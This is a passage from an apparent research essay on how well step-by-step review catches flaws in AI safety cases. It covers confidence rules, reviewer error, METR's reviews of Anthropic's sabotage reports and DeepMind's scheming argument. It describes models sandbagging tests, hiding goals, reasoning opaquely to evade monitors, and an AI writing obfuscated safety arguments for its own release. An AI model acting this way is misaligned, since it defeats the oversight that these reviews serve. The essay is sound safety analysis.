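| 50 | 13% | at least 0% | 99.9% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated the 99.3% figure for a fragment of a safety case that covers responding to a new type of cyberattack within seven days. The fragment has seven components that need a probability: the evidence for each of three activities, a side-claim for each piece of evidence, and the side-claim that joins the activities together. With illustrative probabilities for all seven, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence, the product rule gave a confidence of about 20%. The doubts added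 up to more than 100%, so the rule that sums them guaranteed no minimum confidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect it to be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% for any of these claims, and the fragment is only a small part of the full case.

A coordinator who wants 95% confidence in a whole case therefore needs to set a threshold above 95% on each sheet. But reviewers can't reliably tell 99.3% confidence from 98%, so a stricter threshold may not make their judgements more exact.

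### When a conclusion has more than one support

Both numerical rules penalise thoroughness. If a developer backs up one test with a second, the product rule multiplies by another number below 1, and confidence in the conclusion goes down. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the two rules but no longer do so for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the premises support the conclusion. Their table of formulas includes these results for three premises with credences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

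| How the premises support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their doubts may be related in any way | Sum of doubts | at least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
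| They all remove the same doubts | Highest credence | 90% |
| They remove doubts independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The answer ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so whoever decides how the premises are related can affect the result more than the reviewers do. That person should probably not be the author of the case.

Independence is especially easy to claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a developer is 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. But someone has to justify the independence, and if confidence in it is 90%, overall confidence drops to about 90%, below the 95% from testing alone.

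In DeepMind's argument about scheming, the case holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness, but a coordinator who applied the weakest-link rule to the whole tree would reject it even if only one branch failed. Suppose the reviewers are 80% confident in each branch. The product rule gives 64%, but the chance that at least one branch holds is 96% if the branches fail independently. They may not, because a model that deliberately did badly on the stealth tests could have done the same on the awareness tests. If the branches always fail together, the second adds nothing to the 80%.

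A better formula doesn't always give a higher figure. Each activity in the cyberattack fragment depends on the success of the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying is exactly right there. They get 22% when they leave out the side-claim that joins the activities.

### The price of length

The weakest-link rule has its own problem, which is that longer valid cases are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If reviewers wrongly reject a valid step 2% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a case of seven valid steps passes 87% of the time. A case of fourteen passes 75% of the time, and a case of fifty only 36% (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). For 90% of valid fifty-step cases to pass, reviewers could wrongly reject only about one valid step in 475.

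Ought's reviewers fell far short of this. In the best setting, 10 of 24 arguments for true claims passed, with about four steps each. If every step had the same chance of rejection, that chance was about 19%. At that rate, a fourteen-step case would pass about 5% of the time and a fifty-step case about once in 30,000 attempts. The 19% figure overstates how often reviewers were wrong, since some of the rejected arguments contained bad steps. But even a rate several times lower would make the rule unusable for a long case without some form of appeal.

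One kind of appeal is to send each rejected step to a second, independent panel and reject it only if both panels do. The 2% rate of wrong rejections then falls to 0.04%, and a sound fifty-step case passes 98% of the time. But bad steps also get a second chance, and if each panel catches a bad step 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time. An author who keeps rewording and resubmitting a flawed step also gets extra chances to have it accepted, unless the coordinator keeps the earlier rejections on the record.

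### How much an acceptance should change one's mind

Call a case sound if all its steps are valid, leaving aside whether the evidence is genuine. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that reviewers reject a bad step, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that they reject a valid one. Suppose that a case of *n* steps is either sound or has exactly one bad step, and that the verdicts on different steps are independent. Then:

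- A sound case passes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.
- A case with one bad step passes with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *d*).

By Bayes' theorem, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the case is sound by the ratio of these probabilities:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ / [(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *d*)] = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

With *d* = 80% and *f* = 2%, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 0.98 / 0.20 = 4.9. Someone who was 80% confident beforehand (odds of 4 to 1) should now be about 95% confident (odds of 19.6 to 1). The number of steps cancels out, so the factor is the same whether the case has seven steps or fifty. However, a longer case gives its author more chances to make a mistake, so it may deserve lower confidence to begin with.

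The factor depends almost entirely on the detection rate. Eliminating false alarms would raise the factor only from 4.9 to 5, while raising detection from 80% to 90% would double it. The factor applies once for each bad step, so a case with only one is the hardest to catch.

Length does matter after a rejection. With the same rates, someone who was 80% confident in a seven-step case should drop to about 39% if reviewers reject it, but only to about 73% for a fifty-step case, because reviewers also reject most sound cases of that length. A decision-maker therefore learns very little from the rejection of a long case without knowing which step failed and why.

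### The same calculation with Ought's results

Ought recorded whether top claims were true, not whether every step was valid, but the calculation works in the same way. The factor is the share of true claims that passed divided by the share of false claims that passed. At the setting that Ought chose after seeing the results, it is

(10/24) / (1/25) ≈ 10.4

At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the top claim is true by (12/24) / (8/25) ≈ 1.6. The median with a threshold of 75% gives the same factor, although only half as many arguments pass. If someone was 80% confident in the top claim beforehand, an acceptance raises their confidence to 98% with the factor of 10.4 and to 86% with the factor of 1.6.

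The higher figure rests on a single false acceptance. If one more false claim had passed, the factor would have been 5.2, and with two more it would have been 3.5. A standard approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 75, so the 98% could be anything from 85% to 99.7%. Even this interval is too favorable, because it doesn't account for the result having been found by searching through many settings. For the factor of 1.6, the interval is 0.8 to 3.1, which includes 1, where an acceptance is no evidence either way.

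So Ought's data are compatible with step review being anything from nearly useless to very informative. We think a factor of 2 or 3 is a more sensible guess than 10 for reviewers like Ought's. Estimating the factor precisely would take far more than 25 false arguments, judged under a setting fixed in advance.

To see what such a change means for a decision, we can use a formula that Bloomfield and Rushby give for overall risk. If *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, then

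risk = *P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it isn't)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if the argument is correct and 5% otherwise. At 80% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 1.1%. An acceptance reduces it to 0.8% if confidence rises to 86%, and to 0.2% if it rises to 98%. In both cases, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A developer couldn't use this argument to show that the risk is below 0.1% at any level of confidence.

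### Why more reviewers help only so far

The obvious way to improve these numbers is to put more people on each step. If reviewers' errors were independent, averaging many credences would make the errors cancel. But people who read the same sheet tend to make the same mistakes. Let *s*² be the variance of one reviewer's error and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average of *k* reviewers is

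[*k* *s*² + *k*(*k* − 1) *r* *s*²] / *k*² = *s*² (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. The table gives the typical error of the average, in percentage points, if each reviewer is typically wrong by 20.

| Reviewers | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Correlated errors (*r* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

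With an illustrative correlation of 0.3 between reviewers, ten reviewers are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 3.3. Someone could try to estimate the actual correlation roughly from the individual judgments Ought published, but it must vary a great deal between steps. In the argument about high-school activists, the sheet itself was misleading, so even a hundred reviewers would probably have been misled together. A coordinator who can afford a few more reviewers should look for people with different training, or spend the money on a better rebuttal.

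Several reviewers' verdicts can also be combined in ways other than averaging. Suppose each reviewer independently notices a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time and raises a false alarm 2% of the time.

| Who can reject a step | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sound 50-step case passes | Factor for an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 40% | 2% | 36% | 1.6 |
| Any one of three | 78% | 5.9% | 5% | 4.4 |
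| A majority of three | 35% | 0.1% | 94% | 1.5 |

When most reviewers would miss a flaw, a majority vote of three is slightly less likely to catch it than one reviewer working alone. Letting any one of the three reject a step catches far more flaws, but then almost no long case will pass. The detection rate under that rule is 78% if the reviewers' errors are independent, and lower if they are correlated. It seems better to have someone check whether a lone objection has found a real flaw before the step fails.

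### Three experts who each reject a different step

Majority voting has another odd consequence, which doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Suppose three experts judge an argument with three necessary steps:

| | Containment step | Sampling step | Testing step | Whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Invalid | Valid | Valid | Rejects |
| Statistician | Valid | Invalid | Valid | Rejects |
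| AI tester | Valid | Valid | Invalid | Rejects |
| Majority | Valid | Valid | Valid | Rejects |

Every step wins by two votes to one, so the case passes under the weakest-link rule even though no expert accepts the whole argument. This example is even worse because, at each step, two people from other fields outvote the person who knows most about it.

Legal scholars noticed a version of this problem in courts. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes three judges deciding whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it. A majority can accept each point while a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Christian List and Philip Pettit first treated the problem mathematically in 2002. As *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) restates their result,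 majority voting on logically connected statements can produce inconsistent conclusions even if every voter is consistent. They also proved that no rule, whatever size of majority it requires, can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it treats all voters alike and settles every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement.

There are two common ways to resolve this problem. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) calls them the premise-based procedure, in which people vote on the premises and then infer the conclusion, and the conclusion-based procedure, in which they vote only on the conclusion. Step review with majority votes is a premise-based procedure, which is the more lenient of the two. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that the premise-based procedure accepts anything the conclusion-based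 one accepts. This is because if most people accept all the steps, then most people accept each step.

The premise-based procedure still has considerable advantages. It gives the developer a reason for each rejection and lets specialists vote only on what they understand. Outvoting dissenters is appropriate if their votes are scattered mistakes, but the coordinator can't tell from the 2–1 votes alone whether the dissenters are mistaken or right.

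Counting the dissent across the whole case gives some protection. By the sum-of-doubts inequality, the share of experts who would accept the entire argument is at least 1 minus the sum of the fractions who reject each step. In the example, those fractions add up to 1, so there is no guarantee that anybody accepts the entire argument. To guarantee that most experts would accept a fourteen-step case, the average step could have no more than about one dissenter in 28. When different people review different steps, nobody has an opinion about the whole argument, and the conflict stays hidden. A coordinator with fourteen 2–1 verdicts should therefore be much more worried than one with a single 2–1 verdict and thirteen unanimous ones, although both cases pass.

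### The dispute over numerical confidence

All these calculations need numbers that someone has to estimate or make up. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and found no strong evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. The methods' supporters usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway got implausible answers from nine of the methods by changing the inputs. They had no suitable example to work from for the other three.

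In one example, a safety argument covers 21 hazards. Replacing good evidence about one hazard with very poor evidence lowered the calculated support for the safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77. Then merging nineteen of the other hazards into one lowered it to 0.08, although the system and how well its engineers had managed the hazards had not changed. In another example, reducing confidence in the completeness of the list of hazards from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe from 89% to 86%.

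The best experimental evidence they found came from 31 master's students. When students assessed the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on a five-point scale. One method's calculations differed from the students' answers by about as much. This is somewhat encouraging, but the students' answers could be wrong, and the researchers seem to have used the same answers to set up the method and to test it.

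Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures occur because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that nobody has checked for soundness. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers examine the logic and try to resolve every serious doubt before anyone calculates a probability. At that stage, they would have rejected the argument with one badly supported hazard. For the incomplete list of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula gives a confidence of about 77% at the original setting and close to zero at the extreme one. These results are much more sensible.

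This answers the counterexamples but not the complaint about evidence. Graydon and Holloway asked for tests of whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system do, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's report contains none of these tests. Individual step reviewers would probably fail the first, given how widely credences varied in the Ought experiment. The third is hardly possible for AI catastrophes, since there is no record of them to compare with.

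Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in surveys and interviews showed much enthusiasm for numerical methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one alternative, which is to report how many of the known defeaters the developer has resolved, such as 18 out of 20. This avoids having to invent a probability, but it counts a trivial doubt the same as a fatal one, and a developer can improve the count by listing doubts that are easy to resolve. Researchers continue to propose new calculations, such as the one in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

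A more modest defence is that the exercise shows where an argument is weak, even if the final number is unreliable. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish but thought that trying to estimate it could improve a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend the product and sum of doubts as a supplement for this purpose, because a low credence in one premise has a large effect on both. In the cyberattack fragment, the evidence was least certain, at 60%, for the claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack within a day. Raising that to 90% would increase the product by half, whereas raising either of the other two to 100% would increase it by at most a quarter. The developer should therefore work on detection first, and this advice would still hold if all the numbers were moderately wrong.

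We find this defence convincing when one person or team rates all the steps. In step review, the step with the lowest credence may simply have had the most cautious reviewers. A coordinator could check for this by giving everyone the same two or three practice steps and seeing whose credences are consistently low. Reading the reviewers' written reasons could also keep the developer from spending a month strengthening a step that was already good enough.

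## Flaws that appear only when the whole case is read

The calculations so far assume that a flaw sits in some step, where a reviewer has a fair chance of catching it. Logically, the flaw must be in a step or in the evidence, because the top claim is true if every conclusion follows from its premises, every word keeps its meaning and all the evidence is right. But a step reviewer can catch a flaw only if enough of it shows on their sheet, and honest authors also make mistakes that are spread over several sheets or leave no trace on any. Every reviewer can then answer sensibly and the coordinator can still accept a bad case.

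### A hazard that no claim mentions

Suppose a developer argues that its model won't cause a catastrophe because the company has dealt with theft of the weights, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, but forgets that the model could sabotage the company's own safety research. The reviewers of the three branches have nothing to object to. The top step needs a premise that the list of risks is complete, and its reviewer has to assume it is. Only the person who judges the evidence for that premise can catch the omission, and they have to think of a risk that the case doesn't mention.

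Greenwell and colleagues describe an omission in the safety case for the Swiss plan to bury radioactive waste in clay. A panel of experts chose which uncertain scenarios to analyse. The safety case described how the panel worked but not which suggestions it rejected, so a reader couldn't tell whether it had dismissed an important one. Only one of the two reviewers flagged any omissions in this safety case. Reviewers who read a whole case can therefore still overlook a missing hazard, because it is absent from the full document as well as from each sheet.

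Comparing a safety case with other documents can help reviewers find flaws. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 poses little risk. Anthropic listed the claims that would have to stay true for its assessment to apply to later models. METR pointed out that the list left out a claim from the previous year's report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If that stopped being true, Anthropic's argument that Claude was unlikely to sabotage research at other developers would be much weaker. A step reviewer who saw only that argument might have thought of the condition, but couldn't have known that the list omitted it.

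### Words that change meaning between steps

A coordinator can spot DeepMind's switch from "basic" to "sufficient" awareness by comparing the wording, but a shift is harder to spot when the words stay the same. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives an example. Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4, "when taking on complex tasks", can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks. It then used this claim to argue that the model had not behaved deceptively in tests of its goals.

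METR mostly agreed with the claim but doubted that it applied that broadly. Hiding a bad motive or recognising a test may not be a complex task, and a model could learn to do either during training without writing any reasoning about it. So the claim could hold for sabotaging an experiment but not for hiding a goal.

Separate reviewers would probably miss this. The first would approve the step because its evidence and conclusion are both about complex tasks. The second would have to decide whether deceiving a test counts as complex, without knowing which tasks the author had in mind. If the author had shortened the premise to "Opus 4 can't hide its reasoning", the second reviewer wouldn't even know to ask whether the task was complex.

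A simple script can catch the shortened version by checking that each claim is worded the same way where it is a conclusion and where it is a premise. The script can't detect that two reviewers read "complex" differently, so the coordinator could ask each of them to name a task they think the claim covers, and compare the answers.

### One assumption beneath several steps

Suppose a misaligned model can cause harm only if it passes the alignment tests by deception and the monitors then miss what it does. One reviewer estimates a 10% chance of the first failure, and another estimates a 10% chance of the second. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that can reason well without writing its reasoning down might defeat both safeguards. If that one ability determines whether both safeguards fail, the chance of both failures is 10%, even though neither reviewer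 made a mistake.

Two claims in Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 may have shared a weakness. The first was that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. The second was that ambitious harm is very difficult under monitoring because the model has limited ability to reason opaquely (in ways that people and monitors can't read) and to carry out long plans. METR wanted better measurements of opaque reasoning, and had preliminary results suggesting that the previous model, Opus 4.5, could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off. If Opus 4.6 could do the same, both claims would be weaker.

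METR found a similar dependence among the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. For three of them, Anthropic's argument relied on the alignment assessment, which METR thought was not sensitive enough. In these routes, the model deliberately does poor work across safety research, poisons the training data of future models, or sabotages decisions in major governments. Three step reviewers would each have recorded a moderate doubt, and the coordinator would have seen three small problems in unrelated places.

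A shared assumption can make a case better or worse than it looks. If all three claims are necessary and each has a credence of 90%, the product rule gives 73%, but the true figure is 90% if a single assumption accounts for all the doubt. Treating the claims as independent is dangerous when the author counts safeguards as backups for each other, as in the example with the tests and the monitors. The coordinator has to know which situation applies and can't tell from the credences alone.

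The steps of a safety case also depend on the same author's competence, so a flaw in one can be evidence of flaws in others. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with one test of covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse on the test than reported. This made the model slightly less worrying, but it also made METR slightly more likely to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. If each step had a separate reviewer and only the reviewer of the affected step heard this news, that reviewer would have become more confident in the step, but nobody would have become more doubtful about the rest of the case.

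### Parts that are safe apart but not together

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, studied whether a single safety case could cover the airspace of all its member states. It proposed two arguments that the airspace is safe. One went through the geographic areas in turn, and the other was about the rules for the whole airspace. Greenwell and colleagues point out that neither covered what happens between areas, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next area. Aircraft could follow the safety rules within every area but break them when crossing from one to another. Both reviewers flagged this as fallacious composition, which means inferring that a system has a property because its parts have it, without considering how the parts interact. The study was preliminary, so a later version could have filled the gap.

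A step reviewer had a good chance of catching this flaw, because the inference from safe areas to a safe airspace is a single step and "what about handovers?" is a natural question to ask about it. The difficulty starts when the author responds by adding the premise that handovers are safe. The top step now passes, and somebody has to judge the evidence for the new premise. Suppose controllers in one area stop watching an aircraft when they announce the handover, and controllers in the next start watching when they acknowledge it. Both procedures sound reasonable, but nobody watches the aircraft for a few seconds in between, and a reviewer who sees only one of the procedures can't find that gap.

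The sheet for an interaction therefore needs details from both parts, which undoes some of the splitting. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, since *n* parts make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten parts. Most areas of airspace border only a few others, but in an AI company the model, its tools, its monitors and the staff who respond to alarms can all affect one another.

### The outside review of DeepMind's case

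The six people who reviewed DeepMind's argument about scheming spent about four person-months on it. After some background reading, each read DeepMind's paper alone and noted their concerns. The team started its structured checks of the scope, notation and logic only after that. They built a model of the system, worked out ways in which it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples. They recorded doubts about the logic as defeaters attached to the argument. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that an important part of the case fails.

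The table below sorts some of Barrett and colleagues' findings by whether a reviewer who saw only one step could have made them. We did the sorting ourselves, and nobody has tested it by giving the steps to separate reviewers.

| Finding | Step reviewer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Past accidents contradict the premise that ordinary oversight stops staff from causing severe harm | Yes | The premise is on a sheet, and the accidents are public knowledge |
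| The tests give only weak support for the claim that the model lacks stealth or awareness in deployment | Yes | The tests and the conclusion are on the same sheets |
| The cited papers don't show that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm | Yes | A reviewer with the papers can check |
| AI systems differ from employees in speed, scale and how alike their errors are | Yes | The comparison is a premise in the case |
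| DeepMind doesn't define "severe harm" | Probably not | Each reviewer can supply a different meaning without knowing it |
| There is no model of the system, so it is unclear whether the argument covers tools and memory | Probably not | The gap belongs to no particular step |
| It is unclear whether the case covers mistakes, or scheming combined with human misuse | Probably not | No claim mentions them |
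| DeepMind doesn't state what would end the case's validity, though developers want more capable models | Probably not | Each step concerns the model as it is now |
| There is no assurance about the company's processes | Probably not | Every step is about the model or its oversight |

The first row is the strongest example in favor of step review. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system caused an accident without exceptional stealth because the ordinary checks failed.

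DeepMind could reply that its premise is only about deliberate harm, which these two accidents don't contradict. But a misaligned model with the same access could make a similar change on purpose, and would only have to make it look like an ordinary mistake. That seems to require much less than top human-level stealth, so the inference from the premise would still be weak.

Knight Capital also shows how a missing definition can affect a single step. Since DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, Barrett and colleagues adopted their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion, so by that definition only CrowdStrike is a counterexample. A step reviewer without the definition couldn't know whether to count both incidents as counterexamples.

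We are least sure about the "severe harm" entry in the table. A careful step reviewer could leave the question blank and ask what the term means. A coordinator who had to write a definition for every sheet should have noticed the problem even earlier. Preparing a case for step review can expose some flaws that the step reviewers would miss.

The missing process assurance is harder to find by reviewing one step at a time. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, regulators want evidence about how a company works as well as tests of its product. According to one of the three counter-cases, a developer can't justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm with product evidence alone. A reviewer who sees only one step might wonder who controls changes to the model, but wouldn't know whether another branch of the case covers that.

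Barrett and colleagues held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may have meant it only as research, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Both choices probably lengthened their list of findings. They also say that if they had been working more closely with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early and asked for the missing information. Step reviewers would still have judged fourteen steps of a case that wasn't ready for review.

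### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's claims

METR's reviewers read each Anthropic report as a whole but gave separate verdicts on its main claims. For each claim, they rated the reasoning and how adequate the information was, and recorded whether they agreed. Readers can therefore compare the reviewers' verdicts on the parts with their verdict on the conclusion.

| Subject of the review | Accepted | Disputed or doubted | Conclusion |
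|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | All nine routes to catastrophe are low-risk; the model is unreliable at very complex tasks | It can't hide its reasoning; it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals ("mostly agree" on both) | Agreed, largely on Anthropic's evidence |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 (February 2026 version) | Five of eight routes; the assessment found no dangerous goals; opaque reasoning and planning are limited | The model can't hide its goals ("uncertain"); normal training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and the other three routes ("mostly agree") | Agreed, with extra confidence from weeks of public use |
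| Automated research by Opus 4.6 (spring 2026) | The model can't fully automate research in key fields | This is enough to consider the risk low ("uncertain") | Agreed, on other evidence |

The last row comes from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted the premise and the conclusion but not the inference between them, which is almost exactly the form of a step verdict. One reason was that AI systems could speed up AI progress dangerously without full automation, by doing all the work of running experiments while people still chose the direction of research. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early proxy for research in every other field without explicitly arguing for that choice.

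METR also found problems with the evidence for the premise. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The lowest answer available for the key question was a probability below 50%, so a large risk could remain even if everyone chose it. Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

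Step reviewers could have found most of the faults in the survey, and under the weakest-link rule the uncertain inference would probably have led to the case's rejection. That may not have been a bad outcome, since METR thought the evidence inadequate and Anthropic would have learned which step to repair. Whole-case reviewers who know the field can notice that a badly supported claim is still likely to be true. But nobody deciding whether to release a model in the first place has months of safe public use to draw on.

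Whole-case reviewers can also follow a question from one part of a case to another. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic how much its training had penalised the model's written reasoning, since penalising that reasoning could teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised several sections of its report. METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 between versions of its review, partly because Anthropic addressed some of them.

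METR reached the same overall conclusion as Anthropic in all three reviews, and again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Repeated agreement could mean that the conclusions were right, or that a reviewer who cooperates closely with a developer comes to share its view. Anthropic could also have vetoed both reviews of Opus 4.6, although METR reports having to reword only one minor point.

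### Adding whole-case reviewers or checking the split

The obvious remedy is to have some people read the whole case while others judge single steps, but this takes a lot of time. The review of the DeepMind case took roughly 78 working days. If 33 step reviewers each spent two hours on a sheet, they would need about nine days in total, plus the coordinator's time. Some of the difference comes from work that DeepMind had left undone, such as describing the system and the ways it could cause harm.

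Whole-case review also gives up the confidentiality that splitting offers. Rather than split the material, Anthropic has brought a few outsiders inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Few evaluators get such terms, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a lower tier whose members conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

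The third drawback is that whole-case reviewers are less independent. They know which answer the company wants, and few people have both the expertise and the access, so the same people may review a developer's cases year after year. Some also have other business with the developer. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company.

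A quicker remedy is to have someone check how the case was divided. The checker would read the claim tree, the definitions and the titles of the evidence, but not the evidence. They would look for claims whose wording changes, evidence that several branches share, and places where two parts interact. They would also write their own list of hazards before looking at the author's. The job would probably take days rather than months, and the checker would not need to see test records or security details. The checker should not be the coordinator who divided the tree.

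Such a checker would have had a good chance of finding the undefined "severe harm", the missing claim about other developers and the three arguments that relied on one alignment assessment. The checker would have missed the gap between two handover procedures, which is visible only in the details, and couldn't have learned that one of Anthropic's experiments had gone wrong. For a decision that could lead to a catastrophe, we think a developer should pay for a checker and at least two whole-case reviewers.

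Checking the scope and definitions first avoids wasting the step reviewers' time on a case that has to go back to its author. The whole-case reviewers should write down their own findings before they see the step verdicts, so that the two groups remain independent checks on each other. The whole-case reviewers should not be able to overrule a step's rejection just because they believe the top claim for other reasons. If they know of better evidence, such as months of public use without trouble, the author can add it to the case as a new premise, and a step reviewer can judge how much it supports the conclusion.

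## Arguments written so that no single step looks wrong

An author who wants a false safety case accepted can choose the wording, order and size of its steps to help it pass. The author might be a company with a launch date, or an AI system writing the safety case for its own release. The obvious trick is to plant one bad step and phrase it well. Reviewers have some chance of catching that step, as does an opponent who looks for it. A false argument is harder to deal with when its author doesn't know which step is wrong, because then there may be nobody who can point to it.

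### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* (2020), after testing debate with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are bad, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

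For example, a dishonest author can argue that a number with hundreds of digits is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. The author divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But nobody knows a fast way to factor such a number, and anyone who could identify a false claim would be much closer to doing so.

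Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, since the judge could see that failing to find a factor proves very little, but they do give a general recipe. The argument's author picks a subclaim that would support the answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these two claims is false, and the author doesn't know which. The author then repeats the process for each claim. In their version for formal logic, every round doubles the number of claims, and exactly one claim is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, each with a 99.2% chance of being true.

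Questioning the author about a step wouldn't reveal the flaw, though it might reveal that the author doesn't believe the conclusion.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, one could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. This is mostly their own assessment. According to a reply beneath the post, nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so we don't know how often they would.

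### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a safety case argues that a large program has no exploitable bug. The case has 100 steps that need judgement, one for each module of the program. Exactly one module has such a bug, but nobody, including the author, can tell which one. Each reviewer therefore gives their step a credence of 99%, and is right to do so.

With a threshold of 95%, every step passes and the weakest-link rule accepts a false case. The product rule gives 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, which would be correct if the steps were independent. Here exactly one step is sure to fail, so the real probability that all 100 hold is zero. The sum-of-doubts rule does better, because the doubts add up to 100% and its lower bound on confidence is therefore 0%.

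Any numerical rule that uses only the credences and the shape of the tree must treat an honest case and a dishonest one alike when these are the same for both. Suppose another company has a program of the same size with no exploitable bugs, and the reviewers again can't be more than 99% sure of any module. The coordinator receives the same 100 figures, so the product rule gives 37% to the honest case too. Barnes and Christiano had this trouble with honest arguments about physics. Two of those arguments already had around 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

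The two cases do differ when someone checks a step thoroughly enough to settle it. In the honest case every check finds no error, while in the false one 99 out of 100 find none. To have a 95% chance of finding the single bad step, the coordinator would have to check 95 of the 100. If the conclusion could only fail when at least ten steps were bad, 25 checks would be enough. Barnes and Christiano reach the same view in general terms, and think we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless it has many.

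DeepMind's argument about scheming has about fourteen steps, few enough for someone to check each one thoroughly, as long as each can be settled. The danger is greater with a case of several thousand steps, which an AI could write far faster than anyone could check.

### What a rebuttal can add

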